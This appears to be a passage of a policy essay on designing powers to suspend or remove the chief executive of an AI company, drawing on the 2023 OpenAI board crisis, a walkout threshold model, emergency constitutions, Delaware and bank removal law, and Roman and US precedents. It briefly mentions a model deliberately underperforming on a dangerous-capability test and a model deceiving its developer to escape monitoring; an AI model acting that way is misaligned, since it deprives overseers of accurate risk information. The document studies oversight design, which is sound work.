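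These groups watch one another, so calm investors make engineers more likely to stay, and that reassures the investors further. One firm can also have several of these roles. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier, and then became a possible employer for its staff. When it offered Altman a job, it protected its own position and left the other investors with shares in a company that might soon have no staff.

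Past removals also shape expectations. Singh said that officers who hear of a new coup ask whether the last one succeeded, which is one reason coups tend to recur in the same countries. People at AI companies know that Altman came back. A board that removes a chief executive today therefore starts at a disadvantage, because many bystanders will expect the executive to return.

### How many people it takes to start a walkout

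Suppose an AI company has 770 employees, about as many as OpenAI had in 2023, and its board has just removed the chief executive. Each employee will join a walkout only if they expect at least a certain share of their colleagues to join, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 10% to 70%.

If everyone expects a share *x* of the staff to join, the people willing to join are those whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. For any *x* between 10% and 70%, they make up (*x* − 0.1) / 0.6 of the staff. At the tipping point, the share willing to join equals the share expected to join:

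*x* = (*x* − 0.1) / 0.6, so *x* = 0.25

The tipping point is therefore 25% of the staff, or about 193 people. If employees expect 20% (154 people) to leave in protest, only 128 are willing to do so. When they realise this, the number falls to 86, then to 14, and then to zero. If they expect 77 more people to leave (231, or 30%), 257 are willing, and the number grows to 299, 371, 490, 688 and finally all 770.

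Nobody in this example would go first, because even the most willing employee wants to see 10% of colleagues join. Employees need a reason to expect that others will join, such as a list of signatures, the resignation of a famous researcher or a competitor's offer to hire everyone.

The board can move the tipping point. The sizes of the changes in the table are invented, but the tipping points follow from them.

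| What happens | Effect on staff | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Thresholds run from 10% to 70% | 25%, about 193 people |
| The board publishes convincing reasons | Every threshold rises by 5 points | 37.5%, about 289 people |
| It names a successor whom staff trust | One in five, at every threshold, will stay whatever happens | 40%, or 308 people |
| It guarantees the pay and share sales of those who stay | The lowest threshold rises to 15%; the highest stays at 70% | 33%, about 257 people |
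| It does all three | Thresholds run from 20% to 75%, and one in five will stay | 64%, about 493 people |
| A competitor offers everyone a job at the same pay | Every threshold falls by 5 points | 12.5%, about 96 people |

When published reasons make each employee a little more hesitant, the tipping point moves by two and a half times that amount, because each person who hesitates makes others hesitate. Weak reasons could have the opposite effect by making everyone less hesitant.

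A trusted successor also limits the damage if the walkout spreads to most of the staff, since a fifth of them stay to keep the models running. Staff are unlikely to trust someone they have never heard of, which favors choosing an interim leader before any emergency.

A pay guarantee mainly affects people who would otherwise leave early because they fear for their savings. It can look like a bribe, so a company would do better to write it into its rules years in advance than to announce it during a crisis.

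### Testing the model on 2023

OpenAI's employees behaved much as the model predicts for a protest past its tipping point. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 500 signatures on an early version of their letter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the letter had 738 signatures by 5:10 pm Eastern time on Monday, and that 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of the day.

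The published counts support the model less than they seem to. The model's distinctive prediction is about the first 193 people to sign, and 500 is far beyond that. The counts would look much the same if nearly everyone had been angry enough to sign even if no one else did.

The OpenAI employees' letter came out three days after Altman's dismissal, once Microsoft had offered him a job. Employees could then imagine leaving together for the same place, so each would need fewer colleagues to commit before signing. The timing is only slight evidence that the offer mattered, since they may have waited simply because Altman was still negotiating his return over the weekend.

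The model is better at explaining why the board's position was so weak. The directors never made the removal look settled, and people on their own side undermined it. Mira Murati, their first interim leader, tried to rehire Altman. Emmett Shear, their second, promised to investigate how they had dismissed Altman and said the process had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS. Ilya Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and then signed the letter demanding that the board resign. On Monday, an undecided employee therefore had little reason to expect the directors to win.

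Sutskever's change of sides, which he described as an attempt to save the company, resembles the choice that officers described to Singh.

The board also explained so little that investors had to guess at its reasons. One venture capitalist speculated to Fortune (2023) that someone might have orchestrated the dismissal to get OpenAI's unusual corporate structure overturned. No evidence has emerged for this.

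Even so, three directors were still holding out on Monday night, when 97% of the staff had signed. They gave way the next day.

### Was it about the money?

Some people think OpenAI's staff acted mainly to protect their shares. When the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale could have made many of them rich, and it might have collapsed if Altman had stayed away.

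DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report, based on accounts from current and former employees, that staff had little wish to join Microsoft and used the letter as a bargaining chip. They considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and they feared losing money by moving there. If this is right, many of the 747 signers hoped never to carry out their threat. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so thresholds for signing must have been lower than thresholds for leaving, and the directors could not tell how many signers would have left.

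This does not refute Singh's theory. Shares in an AI company are worth little if its researchers leave, so an employee who cares only about money still has to guess what colleagues will do. Employees could have had low thresholds because of greed and still have moved together because of coordination.

Money probably doesn't fully explain the staff revolt at OpenAI, because employees elsewhere have revolted without such a windfall at stake. Market Basket's employees walked out over Demoulas's dismissal in 2014. His removal in 2025 held. It followed a paid suspension and an outside investigation, and executives were ready to keep the stores running. The comparison is imperfect, since eleven years had passed and the ownership had changed. But Market Basket's board in 2025 took several steps that would raise the tipping point for a staff revolt, and OpenAI's board took almost none of them.

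A company could use anonymous surveys in ordinary times to ask its staff what would make them leave. If protecting their shares would persuade most of them to stay, offering that protection would cost the company little compared with losing them.

### When AI does more of the work

The staff's veto lasts only as long as the company can't work without them. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

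Claude leads 26% of the work, so the employees' veto is largely intact. If 97% of them left, hardly anyone would remain to supervise Claude. But Claude's share has risen sharply in half a year and could soon be much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Engineers may lose their influence first, since Claude already writes most of the company's code. The researchers who choose what to work on would keep theirs for longer.

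Suppose AI in the example can do enough of the work that employees doubt a walkout would achieve much. If that doubt raises every threshold by 10 points, the tipping point doubles to 50%, or 385 people. A removal would then be easier to sustain, whether or not it was justified, and so would an attempt by the chief executive to shut out the board, because staff who resigned in protest would do less damage.

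The veto might also pass to fewer people. If 40 employees ran the systems that direct thousands of AI agents, a tipping point of 25% would be 10 people. A chief executive could choose most of those 40 for their loyalty. Drafters of an override power should therefore ask who can instruct the agents, and whether the override body can change who has that access on the day it acts.

Cloud suppliers would gain influence as staff lost it. AI agents cannot resign, but they need computers to run on, and a supplier may own those computers. Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but they could have more influence in a future dispute than several hundred engineers.

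### Staff who want more caution

In 2023 the staff's veto protected a chief executive, but staff can also press their companies to be more careful. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

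The employees had a good reason to address the government as well as their employers, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated. A prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve than a coordination game, in which people want to do what others are doing once they know what it is.

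The statement is only weak evidence that staff would support removing a chief executive on safety grounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aim as a company, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee risks little by signing something the boss supports. The signatories also did not threaten to leave.

In another letter from 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the two companies were said to be negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused on similar grounds. These signatories were more at odds with their employers, since they opposed something their leaders might want, but they too asked for a change of policy and not a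 change of leader.

A board that removes a chief executive over a hidden safety test might therefore find allies among the staff, some of whom may have run the test, if it can show them enough of the evidence.

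## Writing the grounds for removal in advance

Drafters have to write an override power years before anyone uses it, without knowing what the emergency will be. If they define the trigger narrowly, as an event that anyone can check, a chief executive can evade it. A broader trigger, which requires the override body to judge how serious the situation is, can give the chief executive's rivals a pretext for removal.

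### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the narrow kind of definition a rule and the broad kind a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on dangerous driving is a standard.

Suppose a charter lets a trust suspend the chief executive for releasing, without the board's approval, a model that scores above 60% on a named test of whether it can help make biological weapons. Anyone with the score and the release date can check whether this has happened. But the chief executive could avoid the rule by switching to a test on which the model scores lower, or by using the model inside the company without releasing it. The rule would also miss a model that deliberately did badly on the test, although that model might be the most dangerous of all. And it would let the trust suspend a chief executive for sending the model to three outside experts to find out how dangerous it was.

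A standard such as "conduct that gravely endangers the public" would cover all the dangerous cases and spare the harmless one, but a director who wanted the chief executive's job could apply it to almost any decision. Releasing a model quickly might endanger the public, but so might holding it back while a less careful competitor went ahead. Staff could not tell whether the director was right, so they would decide based on whom they trusted.

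### Schmitt's argument against lists

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who sided with the Nazis after 1933, thought that no rule could identify a real emergency beforehand. He wrote in *Political Theology* (1922, trans. George Schwab) that "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated", and neither can the measures needed to end it. In his view, a constitution can at most name who may act.

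Schmitt reasoned that people can apply a general rule only in roughly normal conditions, and that an extreme emergency is not normal. Someone therefore has to decide, without guidance from the rule, whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. He called that person the sovereign, and concluded that every legal order rests on a decision rather than a rule.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. Alexander Hamilton, who supported constitutional government, wrote in 1787 that the circumstances endangering nations are infinite. The second half is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that the law can specify who decides, set conditions for declaring an emergency, and limit what may be done in response. People may have to obey a decision that turns out to be wrong, but that doesn't put the person who made it above the law. In many democracies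 nobody could successfully suspend the whole legal order, and it would be odd to conclude that those countries have no legal order.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, Lazar objects to the sharp division between normal times, when rules apply, and exceptional times, when they do not. The evidence from 2020 mostly supports her. *The Bound Executive* (2021) examined countries' responses to the COVID-19 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often kept restraining national leaders.

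Even Schmitt conceded that time limits, mutual control and a list of permitted powers would make the question of who is sovereign less significant, but not eliminate it. That is enough for a company's charter, because courts and governments remain above the company, so nobody there becomes sovereign by deciding that a trigger has occurred. Schmitt's argument is therefore a reason to add a general ground to any list, in case the list misses something, rather than to abandon the list.

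A charter that allowed removal on a general ground, such as "whenever safety requires", would make every removal look lawful without restraining anyone. Dyzenhaus describes the same problem in *Constitution of Law*. He warns that judges can make matters worse by claiming to uphold the rule of law when the government has only a statute authorising what it did.

*Demystifying Schmitt* (Posner and Vermeule, 2017) draws from Carl Schmitt the lesson that legal rules cannot keep a political system stable unless people expect one another to support it. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. Well-written grounds can help a removal last only if staff and investors expect others to respect those grounds.

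### How constitutions define emergencies

About nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) sorts the permitted grounds into six types. The table gives the percentage of these constitutions that name each type.

| Ground | 1950 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| War or aggression | 31.9% | 48.6% |
| Internal security | 31.9% | 38.8% |
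| National disaster | 6.9% | 37.6% |
| General danger | 16.7% | 25.7% |
| Economic emergency | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Threat to the constitutional system | 0.0% | 4.1% |

The average constitution named 0.9 of these grounds in 1950 and 1.6 in 2017 (the sums of the columns). Drafters have therefore tended to lengthen the list, and one ground they added, "general danger", hardly defines anything.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also built an index of how much power each constitution gives the government in an emergency. On the grounds for declaring one, a constitution scores lowest if it allows an emergency only for war and natural disasters, and highest if it mentions internal security or general danger. A threat to internal security is less obvious than an earthquake or an invasion, and the government that stands to gain powers is usually the one that judges whether the threat exists.

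The wording matters less than one might hope. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score on the whole index, 0.31 out of 1, so similar texts evidently work differently depending on who can enforce them.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examines 853 declarations of emergency and judges 115 of them, or about 13%, unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, they were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. This is surprising, because a government with more lawful grounds should have less need to break the law. Perhaps governments that intend to abuse emergencies also write longer lists. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that a long list prevents abuse.

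These findings apply to companies, except that the leader's motive is reversed. In 2017, 81% of emergency constitutions let the head of state declare an emergency, so the usual fear is that a leader will invent one to gain power. With an override power, the override body declares the emergency and the leader loses power, so the leader's rivals have a motive to exaggerate and the leader has a motive to deny that anything is wrong. The difference between earthquakes and turmoil probably still matters. If someone steals a model, the override body can point to the theft. A quarrel over strategy is more like political turmoil, since each side can sincerely think the other is the danger.

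*The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two ways to organise emergency powers. In one, based on ancient Rome, the constitution provides for giving someone special powers for a short time. In the other, the legislature grants them by ordinary law, watches how the government uses them, investigates abuses, and extends or withdraws them. A company could borrow from both by putting a few durable grounds in its charter and the technical details in a separate schedule that the override body reviews every year, because AI tests go out of date much faster than charters. Changing the schedule should require the override body's consent. Otherwise, a chief executive's allies could remove a trigger just before he set it off.

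### Delaware's emergency bylaws

Delaware already has a law on corporate emergencies, but it addresses a different problem. Section 110 of its corporation law was written for the Cold War, when a nuclear attack might have killed or scattered a company's directors. The Delaware Code's *Emergency bylaws and other powers in emergency* (2024) works as follows:

1. The board adopts emergency bylaws, which take effect during an attack on the United States or on a place where the company does business, a nuclear disaster, a catastrophe such as a pandemic, a declared national emergency, or an "other similar emergency condition".
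2. Those bylaws may let any officer or director call a meeting, and let whoever attends count as a quorum, the minimum number needed to make a decision.
3. If too few directors can attend, people from a list that the board approved earlier may sit as directors for that meeting.
4. The board may also settle who takes over if officers become unable to do their jobs.
5. Anyone who follows the emergency bylaws is liable only for wilful misconduct.
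6. The emergency bylaws stop operating when the emergency ends.

The older wording of Delaware's law on emergency bylaws might not have covered the COVID-19 pandemic. BCLP's *Emergency Bylaws Considerations in Light of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond*, a law firm's guide to that wording, explains that the emergency had to make it hard to assemble a quorum, and in 2020 directors could meet by video. Delaware amended the law that July, adding pandemics to the list of triggers and dropping the quorum condition, and backdated the change to 1 January. By August 2021 about a fifth of the US-incorporated companies in the S&P 500 had emergency bylaws, according to Skadden's *Adoption of Emergency Bylaws Continues* (2021), and 26 companies in the index had adopted or amended theirs since the pandemic began.

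Schmitt would have predicted the failure, but legislators fixed it within months. A company would find that harder, because if it added a ground for removal after removing someone, people would suspect a pretext.

One advantage of the old condition was that people could check whether it had been met. The D.C. Code's *Emergency bylaws* (2011), the equivalent law in Washington, still defines an emergency as a catastrophic event that prevents a quorum from readily assembling. Arguing that the chief executive is reckless would not meet that definition.

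Section 110 would seldom help an override body. Courts usually interpret a phrase like "other similar emergency condition" by the examples before it, so a hidden test result would probably not count, because it has little in common with a nuclear attack. Even in a real catastrophe, the section gives no one the power to dismiss an officer, so an override power has to come from the charter.

The law on emergency bylaws could also threaten an override power. If a company has no emergency bylaws on the point, officers present at a board meeting during an emergency count as directors, in order of rank, to the extent needed for a quorum. A chief executive could therefore fill some vacant board seats with his subordinates. Emergency bylaws also prevail over the charter where the two conflict, so a board friendly to the chief executive might try to use them to avoid a trust's powers. The trust could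 sue, but a charter clause forbidding this might not be enough by itself. A company with an override power should adopt its emergency bylaws before an emergency arises, and make sure they never let the chief executive's subordinates vote on the chief executive.

### How US regulators remove bank officers

Banking law is a closer model, since it deals with leaders who may be dangerous to people outside the company. Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of status as insured depository institution*, a federal regulator that wants to remove a bank's officer or director has to make three findings:

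- **Misconduct.** The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
- **Effect.** The bank has suffered or will probably suffer loss or other damage, the conduct has harmed or could harm depositors' interests, or the person gained from it.
- **Culpability.** The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

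The regulator first serves a written notice that sets out the facts and fixes a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. It may then suspend the person immediately if it decides this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspension takes effect when the person receives the order, and the person has ten days to ask a federal court to lift it. Once the case is submitted after the hearing, the regulator has 90 days to decide, and the person can appeal to a court. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, a manual from the agency that insures bank deposits, reserves suspension for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank.

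This order of events suits an emergency. The regulator can act on the first day, but it must first put specific accusations in writing. It can't suspend someone and then spend the next two months looking for a better reason.

The three-part test also mixes rules with standards. "Unsafe or unsound practice" is vague, but a regulator who relies on it must still establish harm or gain, and then dishonesty or disregard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three findings are independent and that rivals could make any one of them look true of an innocent chief executive 30% of the time. They would succeed in 30% of attempts under a one-part test, but in only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) under the three-part test. If regulators could establish each finding against a guilty chief executive 90% of the time, they would still meet the three-part test in about 73% of those cases.

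In practice the findings are not independent, since one forged email could support all three. The protection is therefore smaller than the arithmetic suggests, though still worth having. This dependence is also why it matters that the evidence comes from several unconnected sources.

Congress uses nearly the same test for the government-sponsored companies that support the US mortgage market. The U.S. Code's *Removal and Prohibition Authority* lets their regulator remove someone for misconduct that made a loss likely or brought a personal benefit, and that involved dishonesty or wilful disregard for safety. The test is therefore also used outside banking, and an AI company could adapt it by replacing harm to depositors with serious danger to the public.

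A bank regulator has advantages that a company's board lacks. Its officials don't want the job of the person they are removing, and they don't own shares that will fall in value. The regulator also employs examiners who inspect banks routinely, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to bring it evidence. The three findings would be a good test for a company to borrow, but it would also need examiners to gather the evidence.

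### The leader's conduct and the state of the technology

All three of the bank findings are about a person, whereas many of the triggers people propose for AI companies are about what a model can do, such as design a pathogen or improve itself. Both are alarming, but they call for different responses. If a model is dangerous, the company should restrict it, and an honest and competent chief executive may be the best person to see to that. But restricting the model is not enough if the chief executive hid the danger, because that person would still be in charge of the next model.

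A charter can require the chief executive to respond to a dangerous result or incident in set ways, for example by telling the override body within a day and not using the model until safeguards are ready. A chief executive who failed to do this could then be suspended. The table applies this idea to five candidate triggers.

| Candidate trigger | About the leader or the technology? | How a leader could evade it | How rivals could abuse it | What it should allow |
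|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding test results from the board | Leader | Call the results preliminary | Call any late report concealment | Suspension; removal if proved |
| Breaking the company's published safety framework | Usually the leader | Rewrite the framework first | Seize on a trivial breach | Removal only for a knowing, serious breach |
| Defying an order to halt a release or training run | Leader | Rename the project | Issue an order that nobody could obey | Immediate suspension |
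| An incident that the law requires the company to report | Technology, at first | Dispute that it is reportable | Blame the leader for bad luck | An inquiry and full access to records |
| A model crossing a capability threshold | Technology | Change the test | Treat progress as misconduct | Safeguards or a pause |

**Hidden results.** Concealment is the ground for removal that most needs an override power, because a board cannot use its other powers against a danger it does not know about. A vague definition would also do the most harm here, because a large company runs thousands of tests and the board can't read them all. The schedule could name the tests whose results must reach the override body and set a deadline for reporting them. A chief executive might miss the deadline through a clerical error, without hiding anything, so the charter should allow removal only if the executive knowingly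 missed it or repeatedly failed to report after a warning.

**Broken frameworks.** A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and dealing with dangerous ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and forbids them from making materially false statements about how they are managing catastrophic risks. A company can still amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The override power should therefore refer to the version in force when the chief executive learned of the danger. Some promises in a framework are about paperwork, so only a breach that exposes people to serious harm should count.

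**Defied orders.** This is probably the best of the five triggers. It is easy to prove, because the order is in writing and the company either stopped or did not. The leader is warned and can avoid removal by obeying. It also resembles the part of the bank test about breaking a final order. OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release, but its published rules do not make defying that committee a ground for suspending the chief executive. The order would have to be within the committee's authority and clear enough to follow. If the committee told the company to "make the model safe by Friday", the leader could be removed despite trying to obey.

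**Reportable incidents.** SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

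These definitions are convenient because legislators wrote them, so neither the leader nor the leader's rivals can be accused of tailoring them. But SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of a model only once somebody has been hurt, whereas an override body would want to know on the day of the theft. An incident also does not show that anyone was at fault, since thieves can break into a careful company. If every theft put the chief executive's job at risk, the chief executive would have a strong reason to keep thefts quiet. An incident should therefore lead to an inquiry, with suspension only if the chief executive obstructs it, hides the incident or knowingly ignored warnings.

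### Anthropic crosses a threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended registration statement, Anthropic attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and to "what we expect from future models", not to what it had observed from current ones.

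If Anthropic's charter had made crossing a safety threshold a ground for removal, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have removed Dario Amodei that day, ten days before the company closed its public offering. It would have removed him over a forecast that Anthropic itself had disclosed and that nobody had accused him of hiding. His removal would not have slowed the models down, and a successor might have cared less about the threshold. The next chief executive would also have learned to put lower forecasts for future models in writing.

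Crossing the threshold was still serious. Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The company should respond to such a finding by doing what its safety policy requires at that threshold, and the trustees should pay closer attention.

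METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This finding is closer to a trigger based on conduct, but the understatement may have been an honest mistake. It would become a ground for suspension only if someone showed that Anthropic's leaders knew the higher figure in August and kept it from the board.

### Getting evidence to the override body

In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on a memo whose author had not checked some of its main claims. A list of grounds for removal would not have given them better evidence. To get that, the override body needs sources of information that the chief executive does not control.

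The computers that run the tests could automatically send the results to the override body and management at the same time. That would make hiding a result much harder, since the chief executive would have to interfere with the system rather than stay silent. It would also protect an honest chief executive from being falsely accused of concealment. But trustees who receive ten thousand results a week won't read them, so they need at least one technical adviser who works only for them.

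Staff can explain what a number means and whether anyone tried to change it. Members of the override body should be able to call any employee without asking management's permission or disclosing whom they called. A charter could also give named outside evaluators the right to report directly to the override body. That right would have to cover evidence withheld from the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but it does not justify withholding it from the trustees.

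Anyone, including a contractor or a former employee, should be able to bring evidence, because people with a grudge are often the first to notice misconduct. An anonymous tip should be enough to start an inquiry but not to remove anyone, because the accused can't answer a witness nobody can identify, and the override body can't tell whether two anonymous tips came from the same person.

SB 53 gives some of this protection by law. It forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to think the company is creating a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

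This leaves several gaps for a charter to fill. The law may not cover the job of an engineer who happens to see a falsified result. A quarter is too long to wait in an emergency. And Anthropic's trustees are not officers or directors, so the law doesn't require the company to send them anything. A charter could extend the protection to everyone who works for the company and send accusations against the chief executive to the override body within a day. It could also guarantee that whistleblowers keep any shares due to vest, since losing those shares would hurt many AI researchers more than losing their jobs.

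People can abuse these channels too. An employee about to be dismissed might file a report to gain protection, and a rival for the top job might send the override body many half-true complaints. Penalising all false reports would deter honest people who were unsure. It is safer to penalise only deliberate lies, and to require the override body to look for evidence beyond what the accuser supplied.

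### How sure the override body should be

The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *w* be the cost of acting against an innocent leader, *m* the cost of leaving a guilty one in place, and *p* the probability of guilt. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*, which means that

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

Suppose leaving a guilty leader in place does 4 units of harm. If a short, paid suspension of an innocent leader does only 1 unit, the override body should suspend a leader once the probability of guilt passes 20%. If permanently removing an innocent leader does 6 units, it should remove a leader only once the probability passes 60%. The numbers are invented, but the result explains why bank regulators can suspend someone before a hearing and remove them only after one.

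The weak point is the assumption that suspension does little harm. A suspension that set off a staff walkout might do as much harm as a removal. If *w* rose from 1 to 4, the override body would have to be 50% sure before suspending anyone. A company with a trusted deputy ready to take over can therefore act on weaker evidence than one without.

US law has familiar phrases for these levels. "Reasonable grounds to believe" would suit a suspension. The usual standard in civil cases and administrative hearings is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Courts require "clear and convincing evidence" when they want to be surer, but that standard would be hard to meet here because most of the witnesses work for the accused. A preponderance seems a better choice for removal, with a requirement that some of the evidence come from a source independent of the accuser.

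A drafter must also decide who judges whether the grounds for removal are met. If the charter allows removal when the chief executive "has concealed" a result, a court may later examine the facts itself and reinstate him if it reaches a different conclusion. If the charter allows removal when the override body "determines" that he concealed one, the court will probably ask only whether the body acted honestly and on an informed basis. The second wording is safer in an emergency but easier to abuse. One compromise is to let the override body suspend him on a reasonable belief that the grounds are met, since a suspension ends soon anyway, but require a finding with written reasons before a removal becomes permanent.

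### Would written grounds weaken the board?

A Delaware board needs no reason to dismiss its chief executive, so a cautious lawyer might advise it never to write down grounds for removal. If the charter lists five grounds, a dismissed chief executive can argue that the board could remove him only on one of those. Even if he loses in court, the directors have to defend their evidence in public. Market Basket's directors won their case in 2026 partly because they had to show only that they had acted in good faith, not that the walkout they feared was really coming.

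Drafting can deal with much of this. Section 110 provides that it is not "exclusive of any other provisions for emergency powers", and a charter could include a similar sentence preserving the board's ordinary right to dismiss the chief executive at any time, with or without cause. The chief executive's employment contract should preserve the same right. If he would be entitled to severance pay after a dismissal without cause, the company should usually pay it rather than spend a year arguing about whether he met the definition. The payment would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would buy a quick and uncontested departure.

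Listing the grounds has another drawback that no charter wording can remove. Once a company has a special power for safety emergencies, people will notice when the board doesn't use it. Directors might distrust the chief executive over safety but be unable to prove any of the listed grounds, and so dismiss him under their ordinary power. His supporters will then point out that the board avoided the company's procedure for real dangers, an argument they could not have made without the list.

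Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on who holds the override power. The objection mostly fails for a trust like Anthropic's, which has no right to dismiss the chief executive. A charter that let the trust do so on listed grounds would take nothing away from anyone, since the grounds would limit only a new power. Investors and founders would probably refuse to grant that power without them.

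For a board the objection is stronger, and the list should instead serve to make directors act when they might prefer not to. If a listed event occurs, the board must meet within a day or two, hear the evidence without the chief executive in the room, and record in writing why it did or did not suspend him. Directors often hesitate to confront a successful chief executive, and a duty to meet would mean that no single director had to be the one to start. They could still use their ordinary power to dismiss him when the evidence fell short of the list, provided they said openly that their reason was a loss of confidence in him and not a proven emergency.

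## Who starts, who decides and who can overrule them

Even with written grounds for removal, someone has to declare that one has been met. If that person gains from declaring it, careful wording offers little protection. An old principle of constitutional design is that whoever declares an emergency should not gain power from it. The Roman Republic followed this principle for centuries, the United States follows it in part, and Germany's Weimar Republic did not follow it at all.

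### The Roman dictatorship

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was an official who held nearly supreme power for a short time to carry out a particular task, usually fighting a war. The normal procedure was:

1. The Senate, a council made up mostly of former officials, decided that the state needed a dictator.
2. It asked one of the two consuls, the elected heads of the government, to name one.
3. The consul, by custom, named someone other than himself, and the new dictator outranked both consuls.
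4. The dictator chose his own deputy, called the master of the horse.
5. He gave up the office when he had finished the task, or after six months at the latest.

The consul lost authority by naming a dictator, so he had little reason to support a false alarm, but he might also refuse to act in a real emergency. The historian Livy says the Senate wanted Lucius Papirius Cursor as dictator in about 310 BC. Quintus Fabius, the consul who had to name him, hated Papirius because he had once tried to have Fabius executed for fighting a battle against orders. Senators travelled to Fabius's camp to ask him to put the state first. He named Papirius that night and would not speak to the senators when they thanked him. Livy wrote nearly three centuries later and may have embellished the story, but it shows what Romans thought the office required.

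By 82 BC Rome had not had a dictator for 120 years. Lucius Cornelius Sulla had just won a civil war, and both consuls were dead. He wrote to the official in charge of holding elections, recommending a dictator with no fixed term and offering to serve. The assembly could hardly refuse a victorious general, and it passed the necessary law. Sulla eventually resigned. In 49 BC an ally appointed Julius Caesar dictator, and Caesar kept the office for eleven days, long enough to hold elections that made him consul. He later took it again for a year, then for ten years, and in 44 BC for life, and held it until his enemies murdered him weeks later.

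Sulla and Caesar kept the traditional title of dictator but controlled the people who awarded it. A company could have the same problem if its rules separate those who propose removing a leader from those who decide, but one faction chooses both.

### Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in 1967, deals with presidents who cannot do their job. Section 4 covers a president who is unable or unwilling to admit it:

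1. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet tell the leaders of both houses of Congress in writing that the president is unable to carry out the duties of the office. Congress may by law replace the cabinet in this role with another body.
2. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
3. The president can write to the same leaders that no inability exists, and gets the powers back unless the vice president and a majority of the cabinet object within four days.
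4. If they object, Congress must assemble within 48 hours, if it is not already sitting, and has 21 days to decide.
5. The vice president stays in charge only if two thirds of each house agree that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise the president returns.

The vice president must support the declaration and gains the president's powers from it, an arrangement the Roman custom avoided. The amendment makes up for this by requiring other people's agreement. The president chose the cabinet members, and they do not get the president's job, so they are unlikely to join a plot lightly. Congress then makes the final decision. If every member votes, 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators can restore the president. Impeaching and convicting a president is easier, because the House of Representatives can impeach by a simple majority.

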